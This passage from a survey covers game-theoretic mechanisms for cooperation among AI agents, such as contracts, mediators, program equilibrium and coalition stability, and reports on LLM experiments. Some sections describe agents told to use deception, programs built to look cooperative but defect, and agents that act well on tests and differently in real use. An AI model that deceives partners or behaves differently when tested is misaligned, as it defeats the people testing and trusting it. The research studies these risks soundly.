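The remedy for two players is a contract that takes effect only if both accept it. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, first shows that the right to refuse payments is not enough alone. In Jackson and Wilkie's game, A can refuse every payment from B and offer B 1.5 for contributing alone, which gives A 2.5.

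Yamada then links the payments, so that all of them lapse if anyone refuses one. Each player accepts only if the offers are exactly the agreed ones. If a player changes its offer, the whole agreement therefore lapses and everyone returns to the outcome without payments. With any number of players, linked contracts can support the outcome with the highest total payoff, as long as each player gets at least what it would get in some equilibrium without payments.

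### What the mechanisms guarantee

Theorem 1 of Tewolde and colleagues covers all four mechanisms. If a combination of actions gives every player more than they get in some Nash equilibrium of a one-round game (universal defection, for example), then with mediation or contracts there is a subgame perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. The same holds for repetition and for reputation with a complete record of past play, provided that δ is high enough.

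The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger for all four. Agents play the better combination and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

- **Repetition:** Agents play grim trigger itself, which deters defection if δ is high enough.
- **Reputation:** An agent loses its good standing only if it fails to do its part when everyone it is playing with is in good standing. To apply this rule, agents need the records of their partners' past partners, and so on back to the start.
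- **Mediation:** The mediator plays the better combination if everyone delegates. Otherwise it plays the original equilibrium for those who did. An agent that stays out can therefore get no more than its original payoff.
- **Contracts:** Each agent that does its part collects from every other agent a sum larger than anyone could gain by deviating. Doing one's part is then strictly dominant, and if all do so, the payments cancel out.

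With mediation and contracts, the agents must also choose a mediator or contract design. In the proof, they all propose the right design, vote only for it, and play the original equilibrium if another design wins or any agent rejects the contract.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If every agent expects the others to reject any contract and then defect, none can change the outcome by accepting alone. So even perfectly rational agents may fail to use a mechanism that would make them all better off.

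### How language models used them

CoopEval (Tewolde et al., ICML 2026) tests how often language models reach the good equilibrium. It counts Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two of its six models. The others are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the three-agent public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma with four price levels, and a *trust game*. In the trust game, agent 2 already holds $1 of agent 1's money, and agent 1 decides whether to invest another $4. Agent 2's business quadruples the investment, and agent 2 decides whether to share the proceeds equally without seeing agent 1's choice.

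The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that models would not just recall a famous game. For repetition and reputation, they set δ at 0.8 and showed models the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and voted for every design it approved of, and only the winning design took effect. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

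On the scale below, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
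| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Nearly all of the lead that contracts have over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms are within 0.04 of each other. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator design made it worthwhile, and with three players, one such failure can stop the mediator from cooperating. Models accepted winning contracts more reliably. The contracts they designed for this game were also better than the mediators they designed, and 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant.

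In the trust game, agent 1's investment creates the whole gain, and the total is the same whether agent 2 shares it or keeps everything. A high score therefore shows that agent 1 invested, but not that agent 2 treated it fairly.

In other games too, one model can do badly even when the overall average is good. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. These figures varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

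Tewolde suggests that the ranking may reflect how easily a model can see what a mechanism changes. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to one decision. A reputation system requires an agent to interpret a history and guess what it implies about future behavior, and models did worse when they had more history. They also did worse as δ rose, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma, when models saw only the partner's own record, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

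### Selection and stated reasons

The first results assume that every model makes up an equal share of the population. In practice, people would probably copy the agents that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this copying with 1,000 steps of *replicator dynamics*, in which strategies that earn more than others become more common, starting from equal shares.

Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, and the score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose to at least 0.99, because models that defected or failed to delegate earned less and lost their share to models that cooperated with one another. In the public goods game with repetition, the average payoff rose from 1.17 to 1.50, the payoff for full cooperation. The researchers did not run selection for reputation because partners changed, leaving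 no fixed match-ups to compare.

The simulation is good evidence that selfish selection need not destroy cooperation, but it only changed the shares of six existing models. It did not let agents search for new ways to exploit a mechanism, though people who train agents for profit would have reason to let them.

The models' written reasoning also fits the idea that cooperation had become the selfish choice. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, sorted this reasoning into 15 types of justification. Under the mechanisms, models most often justified cooperating as a way to maximise their own payoff or as an equilibrium strategy. Under reputation, the reasoning for 58% of decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached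 its choice, but the behaviour supports the same interpretation, since these models almost always defected without a mechanism.

Tewolde calls the ranking a starting point rather than a verdict. The study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. The games are small and abstract, each match-up ran only three times, and newer models have since superseded all those tested. The scores also cover only the players, so a price-fixing agreement would count as a success.

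### Mechanisms in a simulated market

Contracts did much worse in a more complex setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the other's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 on, the researchers added agents that always cheated, until there were 16 of them.

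The honest agents earned an average of 1,209 points each when they could only communicate, and 1,556 with a mediator that completed trades for both sides. With contracts, they earned 1,130, less than with communication alone.

Agents made only 2,717 trades with contracts, against 12,563 with communication alone. Each contract took several steps to propose, review and sign, and many agents saw the penalty clause as a risk. Agents also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Delegating to the mediator took one step and cost nothing, and neither side could cheat if both delegated. The number of trades can't fully explain the difference in earnings, though, since agents with a mediator made only 8,330 trades and still earned more than those with communication alone.

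The study had one run per condition and a single model, so the small gap between contracts and communication alone may be due to chance. But the two sets of results are compatible. In CoopEval's contract games, agents met once, defection was the dominant strategy without a contract, and payments were automatic. In the market, agents dealt with the same neighbours for many rounds and remembered who had cheated, which means many trades would have gone through without contracts. Contracts probably help most when agents will not meet again and can rely on enforcement.

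Even good enforcement covers only what the contract specifies. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that if contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents achieve and the best outcome for the group. Agents can close this gap if they give some weight to the group's welfare.

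## Agents that can read or predict each other

A contract makes a promise credible because someone enforces it. An agent may not need an enforcer if others can inspect in advance how it will decide. It can adopt a rule such as "cooperate if the other does", and the others can check that it has. People also make *conditional commitments* of this kind. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops promising to match their competitors' prices, which can make the monopoly price every seller's dominant choice. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* points out that computer systems could be much better than people at making such commitments and at letting others see how they work internally.

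### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2, on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and on cleaning the other town's streets at 0. In units of 10,000, each fund gets 4 if both spend on global warming and 3 if both clean their own streets. If only one cleans its streets, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to each, so both funds clean their own streets.

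Suppose each fund submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, so each fund gets 2 under the original payoffs. If one fund submits a different program, the other fund's program defects, and the fund that switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for games played by programs that can read each other's code. Any payoffs that the players can produce by acting independently, and that give each at least its minimax payoff, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium. Such programs can therefore sustain cooperation in a single round, as patient players can in a repeated game. As in repeated games, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the players still face the bargaining problem of choosing among equilibria.

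The identical-code rule is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, an extra comment in one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't affect what the program does. The two funds' programs would probably differ anyway, because each would contain code for its own fund's causes.

### Searching for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the test of identity with a test of behaviour. A program of this type, often called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. FairBot can therefore cooperate with programs whose code is entirely different from its own, and no program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

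Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. Both proof searches succeed because of *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.

1. If P has a proof, both FairBots find it and cooperate, so P is true.
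2. The proof system can work this out from FairBot's code, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
4. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. The 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, and two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) verifies this result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

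The same argument can also produce defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) discusses CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues also settled the case where CupodBot meets FairBot, in which CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects.

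Proof search is also impractical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how their programs behave by proving theorems about them, because running the searches would take too long. FairBot only searches for proofs up to a length limit, so it may miss a longer proof that the other program would cooperate, and defect. If the other program is a large neural network, proving anything useful about its output may be impossible.

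### Simulating the other program

A program could instead simulate the other program and copy its action, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy it. If ε is 1%, two such programs run an average of 99 nested simulations before one cooperates immediately. Every level above then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

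To see why this is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability *p*. The other program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the player's average payoff is

1 − *p* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

This payoff rises with *p* as long as ε is below 0.5. With an ε of 1%, always defecting earns 1.02 and always cooperating earns 2. The levels of simulation work like the rounds of a repeated game between tit-for-tat players, with 1 − ε in place of the continuation probability δ. Like δ, 1 − ε has to be above 0.5.

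Simulation requires only the ability to run the other program, not to understand it. It takes computing time and carries a small chance of cooperating with a defector. The designers need not all choose the same method, since *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulating and proof-searching programs also cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

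This simple version fails with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so with an ε of 1% each simulation starts 1.98 more on average, and their number can grow without limit. Simulating one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always help, because a program that defects may be cheating or punishing the third player for cheating.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many levels deep the simulations go. Any number of players can then cooperate whenever cooperation gives each player more than that player's minimax payoff. But unless the programs store and reuse their simulation results, their expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

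Without a shared sequence, programs may fail to punish at the same time. In the paper's example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. The first can run off with 14 instead, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off at random three times out of four. The other two programs each detect this with a probability of three quarters, independently of each other, so both hire the lawyer only 9 times out of 16. The first pirate then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from cooperating. The problem does not arise in the public goods game, where each agent's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff whatever the others do.

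### Cooperating because the other agent is similar

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know they are alike, for instance because they run on the same model. The argument for cooperating with a similar agent in the prisoner's dilemma has four premises.

1. The other agent makes decisions in much the same way as this one, and faces the same choice.
2. So if this agent cooperates, the other probably will too, and if this agent defects, the other probably will too.
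3. This agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
4. An agent should choose the action that, once chosen, gives it reason to expect the best result.

If the similarity is strong enough, the agent should cooperate. The fourth premise holds under *evidential decision theory* but not under *causal decision theory*, in which an agent should consider only what its choice brings about. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, but leaving an umbrella at home does not keep the rain away. Likewise, this agent's choice does not affect the other's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does.

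Defenders of the argument can point out that two agents who follow it get 2 each, while two who reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can accept this but reply that each cooperator would have got 3 by defecting. That reply is less convincing for exact copies, because two copies running the same deterministic program on the same input must make the same choice. Some philosophers therefore treat the copies' choices as logically linked, not just correlated.

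A developer who supplies the same agent to both sides can avoid this dispute. The developer's design causes both choices, so even causal decision theory favours building agents that cooperate with their copies. But a customer who could secretly alter one copy would still gain by making it defect. Program equilibrium also avoids the dispute, because the other program reads the submitted code and responds to it.

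*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) represents how similar agents are by the probability *b* that, if one agent changes its choice, each of the others makes the same change. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches to cooperation loses 1 and gains 2*b* on average, so it does better by switching if *b* is above 0.5. In the public goods game with *n* agents, when one agent switches to contributing, an average of *b*(*n* − 1) others do too. Switching raises the agent's expected payoff if *b* is above the threshold given earlier for δ under grim trigger.

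Above the threshold, the model's only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute, whereas universal defection remains an equilibrium under repetition or contracts. Kundu and colleagues use the model to describe how language models decide, and do not try to settle whether evidential reasoning is correct.

### How language models respond to similarity

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that both agents were trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times.

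When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose largely at random throughout.

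The models' written reasoning reflected the philosophical dispute. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection was dominant even against an agent that reasoned identically, while others calculated expected payoffs and sometimes derived the 50% threshold themselves. Most tried to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 began to cooperate at much lower scores, as the theoretical model predicts.

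Other results fit the theory less well. In the three-agent public goods game, the threshold is also 0.5, but only one of the five models tested, Gemini, cooperated at high rates. When the researchers described the agents in the prisoner's dilemma as, say, 20% different instead of 80% similar, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

Cooperation was also about the same for nearly every source of the score. The researchers attributed the score in turn to ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests, the prisoner's dilemma itself, and coin tosses and die rolls that had nothing to do with either agent. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100%.

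The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs of models, either by measuring how often their answers agreed or by asking each model to judge the other's answers and explanations. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is mutual cooperation.

| Basis of the similarity score | Agreement between answers | Models' own judgement |
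|---|---|---|
| Decision theory puzzles | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Personality test | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Expert exam questions | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The models often answered the exam questions differently but still judged one another to be very similar. Kundu and colleagues rank the best agreement-based scores just above mediation, but they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with an average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, both mediation and repetition scored higher in the earlier study, which used somewhat different models.

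A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it predicts what the other agent will do in the game being played. A high score from a personality test could lead Gemini to cooperate with GPT-5.4 mini, which would defect and take 3 points while Gemini got nothing. Anyone who can fake a score could exploit an agent in the same way. This problem may matter more as models improve, because Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, cited by Kundu and colleagues, linked greater capability to more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory.

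### Language models that read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict from a program's code if the program will cooperate. They gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that involved chance.

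That might be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose a reader cooperates with programs that it judges to be cooperative, and its judgement is right with probability *a*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a program that cooperates then earns 2*a* on average, and one that defects earns 3 − 2*a*, so cooperating earns more if *a* is above 0.75. But the people who wrote the 239 programs were not trying to fool a reader, and an agent with something to gain would try to.

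In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games against each other. Each agent rewrote its program nine times, and could see its opponent's previous program each time. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents told to use deception tried to exploit their opponents more often, but did not earn substantially more than them.

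Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated selection among the three types. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. This is only weak evidence about transparency, because each game had ten rounds and simple reciprocity worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. The programs also analysed the opponent's code much less after the first version.

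### Can agents verify a neural network?

Most AI agents are not short programs, and seeing only part of how an agent works may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency makes no difference if every player can change what its program does without changing what the others observe. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game (leaving aside strategies that involve chance). For example, if B cooperates after inspecting A's program, A can switch to a program that looks the same but defects, and get 3 instead of 2.

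This is a problem for testing agents from the outside. An agent could behave well on every test input and differently on other inputs, so tests deter defection only if the agent cannot tell them apart from real interactions.

Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation if it reveals something about the opponent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs that received incomplete information about their opponents. When the programs required 80% confidence that an opponent was one they would cooperate with, information that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity produced no cooperative equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The exact figures depend on the programs chosen, but such a sharp threshold means a small loss of transparency could end cooperation entirely.

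Researchers can already extract some relevant information from language models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimates what a model believes about its opponent, and how likely the model is to defect, after each sentence of its reasoning. In one game, the probability of defecting rose sharply once the model concluded that its opponent always cooperated. This information would be useful to a partner, but tracking one model's reasoning in a simple game falls far short of guaranteeing how it will act elsewhere. Agents that wanted to merge their goals into a single successor would also need such a guarantee.

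*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This requires no formal proofs, but it loses FairBot's protection against exploitation because an interpreter can be wrong.

Agents could instead hand a decision to a short program that others can read, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. The others would still need to know that the program will run and that the agent cannot override it, which requires a trusted host, much like a mediator. This approach works only for decisions simple enough to leave to a short program.

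## Agreements that no subgroup wants to leave

Program equilibrium and the theorem of Tewolde and colleagues on mediators and contracts protect an agreement only against agents that deviate alone. But agents that can talk can also plan to leave together, and two agents may gain from a move that would hurt either of them if it acted alone.

### Deviating together

A *strong Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no group of agents can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else keeps theirs. A group can have just one member, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

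Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection, its only Nash equilibrium, is not strong because both agents gain if they switch to cooperation together.

A *coalition-proof equilibrium* only has to withstand a group's departure if no members of that group would gain by breaking its new plan. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes this weaker test, since each agent would gain by breaking a joint plan to cooperate. The weaker test is the right one when members of a departing group can only talk, but a group that can bind its members with a contract calls for the stricter test.

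The core and the Shapley value belong to cooperative game theory, where agreements are binding. They describe only how to divide the money, given what each group could earn on its own.

| Concept | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Nash equilibrium | Strategies | No group can deviate so that all its members gain |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Strategies | The same, but ignoring plans that the group's own members would break |
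| Core | Divisions of money | No group could earn more on its own than it receives |
| Shapley value | Divisions of money | Each agent receives its average contribution |

### Three agents and a job worth 120

Suppose a client pays 120 for a job that takes three agents, A, B and C. Any two of them could do a smaller job for *p* instead, and an agent alone earns 0. Agents who do a job together can divide the money as they like.

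A division is in the core if every pair receives at least *p*. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so the amounts the pairs receive add up to twice 120, or 240. Every pair can receive at least *p* only if 3*p* is at most 240, which means *p* is at most 80. When *p* is at most 80, an equal split of 40 each is in the core, because every pair receives 80. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when *p* is at most 80.

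| What a pair can earn (*p*) | What a pair gets from an equal split | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | Any in which nobody gets more than 50 |
| 80 | 80 | Only 40 each |
| 90 | 80 | None |

At *p* = 70, the equal split is stable, and so are many unequal ones, such as 50, 50 and 20. Choosing among them is again a bargaining problem.

At *p* = 90, some pair always gains by leaving, because however the agents divide 120, the two with the smallest shares get at most 80 between them. If all three take 40, A and B can leave and get 45 each. C then has nothing, so it can offer A 50 to join it instead and keep 40. B, now left out, can offer C 45. Going back to the full job doesn't help for long. A split of 50, 50 and 20 is better for everyone than 45, 45 and 0, but A and C receive only 70 between them and could earn 90 by leaving.

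This endless bidding requires agents to be free to offer any split. Suppose instead that every group has to share its earnings equally, and that a group forms if all its members name it. All three naming the full group is then a Nash equilibrium at *p* = 90, since an agent that names another group on its own earns nothing. It isn't a strong one, because A and B can both name their pair and get 45 each. Once they do, C can't offer either of them more than 45, so the pair is a strong Nash equilibrium. The equal-sharing rule ends the bidding, but the three agents together earn 90 instead of 120.

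### A general condition for a stable division

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the condition under which a game of this kind has a non-empty core. The condition assigns each group a weight of zero or more, so that for every agent the weights of the groups it belongs to add up to 1. The *Bondareva–Shapley theorem* states that the core is non-empty if and only if, for every such set of weights, the groups' earnings multiplied by their weights add up to no more than the full group earns.

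The weights can represent working time. Each agent has one day and may divide it among several groups, and a group that works for half a day earns half of what it would in a full day. A stable division of the earnings exists if the agents cannot earn more in total under any such timetable than by all working together for the whole day.

In the example, the timetable that matters has each agent spend half a day in each of its two pairs. The three pairs then earn 1.5*p* in total. At *p* = 70 that is 105, which is less than the 120 from the full job, and at *p* = 90 it is 135, which is more.

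The difference of 15 is also the price of a remedy. If a sponsor adds 15 to the payment for the full job, the agents can take 45 each, and no pair can do better. A fee of 10 for any pair that leaves would work too, because it lowers what the pair can earn to 80. (A shared norm against breaking away could have the same effect as the fee.)

The core treats what a group can earn on its own as fixed, although it often depends on what the remaining agents do. This limitation matters for public goods. In the three-agent public goods game, an agent that leaves gains if the other two keep contributing but loses if they stop, so no single number can describe what it would earn alone.

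### Fair shares and stable shares

The *Shapley value* gives each agent its average contribution. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which it raises the group's earnings. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining. In the example, the first agent to join adds 0, the second adds *p* and the third adds 120 − *p*. Each agent is equally likely to be in any of these positions, so its Shapley value is

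(0 + *p* + 120 − *p*) / 3 = 40.

The Shapley value is 40 whatever *p* is. It is in the core at *p* = 70, but at *p* = 90 the core is empty.

Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the properties that make this division fair. Agents that contribute equally to every group get equal shares. An agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. If the agents play two games, an agent's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in each. No other division of the whole total has all these properties.

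They illustrate the idea with a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern, so all three have the same Shapley value despite their unequal sizes. The core is empty, as in the three-agent example when a pair can earn the full 120.

A fair division can be unstable even when a stable one exists. Suppose A owns a dataset, and B and C each have a computer that could process it. A can earn 120 with either of them, all three together also earn 120, and B and C earn nothing without A. If B got anything, A and C would receive less than 120 and could earn more without B. The same is true of C, so the only division in the core gives all 120 to A. The Shapley value gives A 80, and B and C 20 each. Many people would find this fairer, since A needs one of the other two, but A and C together get only 100 and could earn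 120 by leaving. The core is also very sensitive to competition between B and C. If C's computer breaks, every way of sharing the 120 between A and B is in the core.

The two concepts always agree when an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In the example with *p*, this holds up to *p* = 60, where the third agent adds as much as the second. Between 60 and 80, the equal split is still in the core, but the general theorem no longer guarantees it. Eslami (2026) points out in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* that the theorem does not carry over to teams with diminishing returns. Teams of AI agents often have diminishing returns because a second agent with the same skills adds little.

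An unstable division can still match what agents earn on average. Bachrach and colleagues trained agents by trial and error to form teams and divide a reward, and found that the agents' average earnings were close to the Shapley value. Only members of the winning team received a share of the reward, so the result describes averages over many games, not the split in any one game.

### From lasting to forming

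The core also doesn't account for what happens after a group leaves. At *p* = 90, A gains 5 by leaving with B, but if A expects C to lure B away next, it may prefer to stay. In models of *farsighted stability*, which include these later moves, an arrangement is stable if no group can start a chain of moves that ends in an arrangement all the group's members prefer.

Farsighted stability still describes only which outcomes agents could settle on, not whether they will reach them. *Dynamic* models of coalition formation therefore represent how agreements change over time. In each round, agents may form or dissolve agreements, and they agree to a change only if it improves their expected long-run payoff. The models assume that each agent has correct beliefs about what the others will do.

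Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, analyses a model of this type. Agents can sign an agreement, and the resulting coalition can later sign a larger agreement with others. Everyone an agreement covers must consent to signing it. If a smaller agreement ends, every larger one built on it ends too. Heitzig considers two exit rules. Under *unilateral* exit, any one member can end an agreement, while under *unanimous* exit, everyone in the largest affected coalition must consent.

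The members of a new agreement share the gain from it in fixed proportions. They measure that gain against what they would get without it, so the order of signing affects the final division. Suppose countries A, B and C are negotiating emissions cuts. Without any agreement, each gets 2.5. If A and B sign first, they get 3 each, while C gets 4.5 because it benefits from their cuts without making more of its own. An agreement among all three can give them 13.5 in total.

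If all three countries sign at once, each gets 4.5. If C joins after A and B have signed, the remaining gain is 3, and splitting it equally gives C a total of 5.5 and A and B 4 each. Each country would therefore prefer to sign after the other two.

In the job worth 120, waiting is a disadvantage because an agent left out of a pair earns nothing on its own. At *p* = 90, A and B get 45 each by signing first. When C joins, each of the three gets another 10, so A and B end up with 55 each and C with 10.

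### Once everyone has joined, the agreement lasts

Heitzig proves that if a coalition of all the players forms, they never dissolve it. This holds under both exit rules, however patient the players are. The result requires that the full coalition produces more in total than any other arrangement, and that every signatory gets a positive share of the gain from an agreement.

Under unanimous exit, the full coalition breaks up only if every member expects to gain, which is impossible because their total payoff is already as high as it can be. Under unilateral exit, suppose A wants to end its earlier agreement with B, which would also end the full coalition. A could have done this just before C joined, with the same result, and would have preferred that to signing, so the full coalition would not have formed. No player gains by ending only the last agreement, because that returns them all to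 a situation they chose to leave.

The full coalition lasts at *p* = 90, even though the core is empty, because the rules of Heitzig's model don't allow the offers that would break it up. In the division of 55, 55 and 10, A and C receive 65 between them, though they could earn 90 as a pair. But C cannot offer A a larger share than B did, because the sharing rule fixes the split. A would have to end its agreement with B and sign a new one with C, which would again give it 45 and then 55 at best. Patient agents can also end up outside a core that isn't empty. At *p* = 70, A and B gain by signing first if δ is above 0.3, and the final division is then about 52, 52 and 17.

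The model also leaves out some tempting ways to cheat. It does not cover an agent that withdraws while the others carry on, which is the profitable move in the public goods game, or one that stays in the coalition but fails to do its part. Some other mechanism, such as the contracts or repeated dealings described earlier, has to prevent that.

### When the full coalition forms

It is harder to show that the players reach the full coalition at all. Heitzig proves that they do under any of three conditions.

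- **Impatient players:** If δ is low enough and every agreement benefits its signatories immediately, nobody finds it worthwhile to break one in the hope of a better deal. The coalitions only grow, and *n* players need at most *n* − 1 steps to form the full coalition.
- **Three players:** The only way to avoid the full coalition for ever would be to keep forming and dissolving pairs. But the agents that dissolve a pair are among those that formed it, and an agent can't gain from both moves. (Under unilateral exit, the proof also rules out certain exact ties.)
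- **Small disputes over division:** Each player's best and worst final shares must differ by less than its share of the gain from including everyone. The proof is complete only for unanimous exit.

The last condition is hard to meet. In the job worth 120 at *p* = 90, an agent's final share can vary by 45, from 10 to 55, while its share of the gain from adding the third agent is only 10. The full coalition still forms, but only because there are three players.

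If none of these conditions holds, four or more players may keep regrouping forever, even when all of them would prefer some version of the full coalition. Each version divides the payoff differently and can be reached from only one set of earlier agreements. Moving from those agreements to the full coalition requires everyone to sign, so players who would do better in another version can refuse.

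Heitzig does not yet know whether such endless regrouping can happen. An earlier definition of a worthwhile move allowed an example in which two pairs took turns forming and dissolving. Under the current definition, a new theorem rules out any cycle with a fixed order, because some player always reaches a point where it would rather stay. No one has ruled out regrouping in a random order.

Some evidence suggests that it would be unusual. Heitzig drew several hundred sets of parameters for each of two four-player economic models, and every equilibrium found ended in the full coalition. However, that search used the earlier definition and has not been repeated.

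In a separate simulation, payoffs were chosen to encourage regrouping, and players sometimes made mistakes. At one error rate, players spent 18% of their time in the cycle of forming and dissolving pairs. At a much lower error rate, they spent less than 0.01% of their time in it.

### Why fast negotiation can make agreement harder

A higher δ makes the full coalition harder to guarantee in Heitzig's model, whereas in the repeated games described earlier it makes cooperation easier because agents have more to lose from retaliation.

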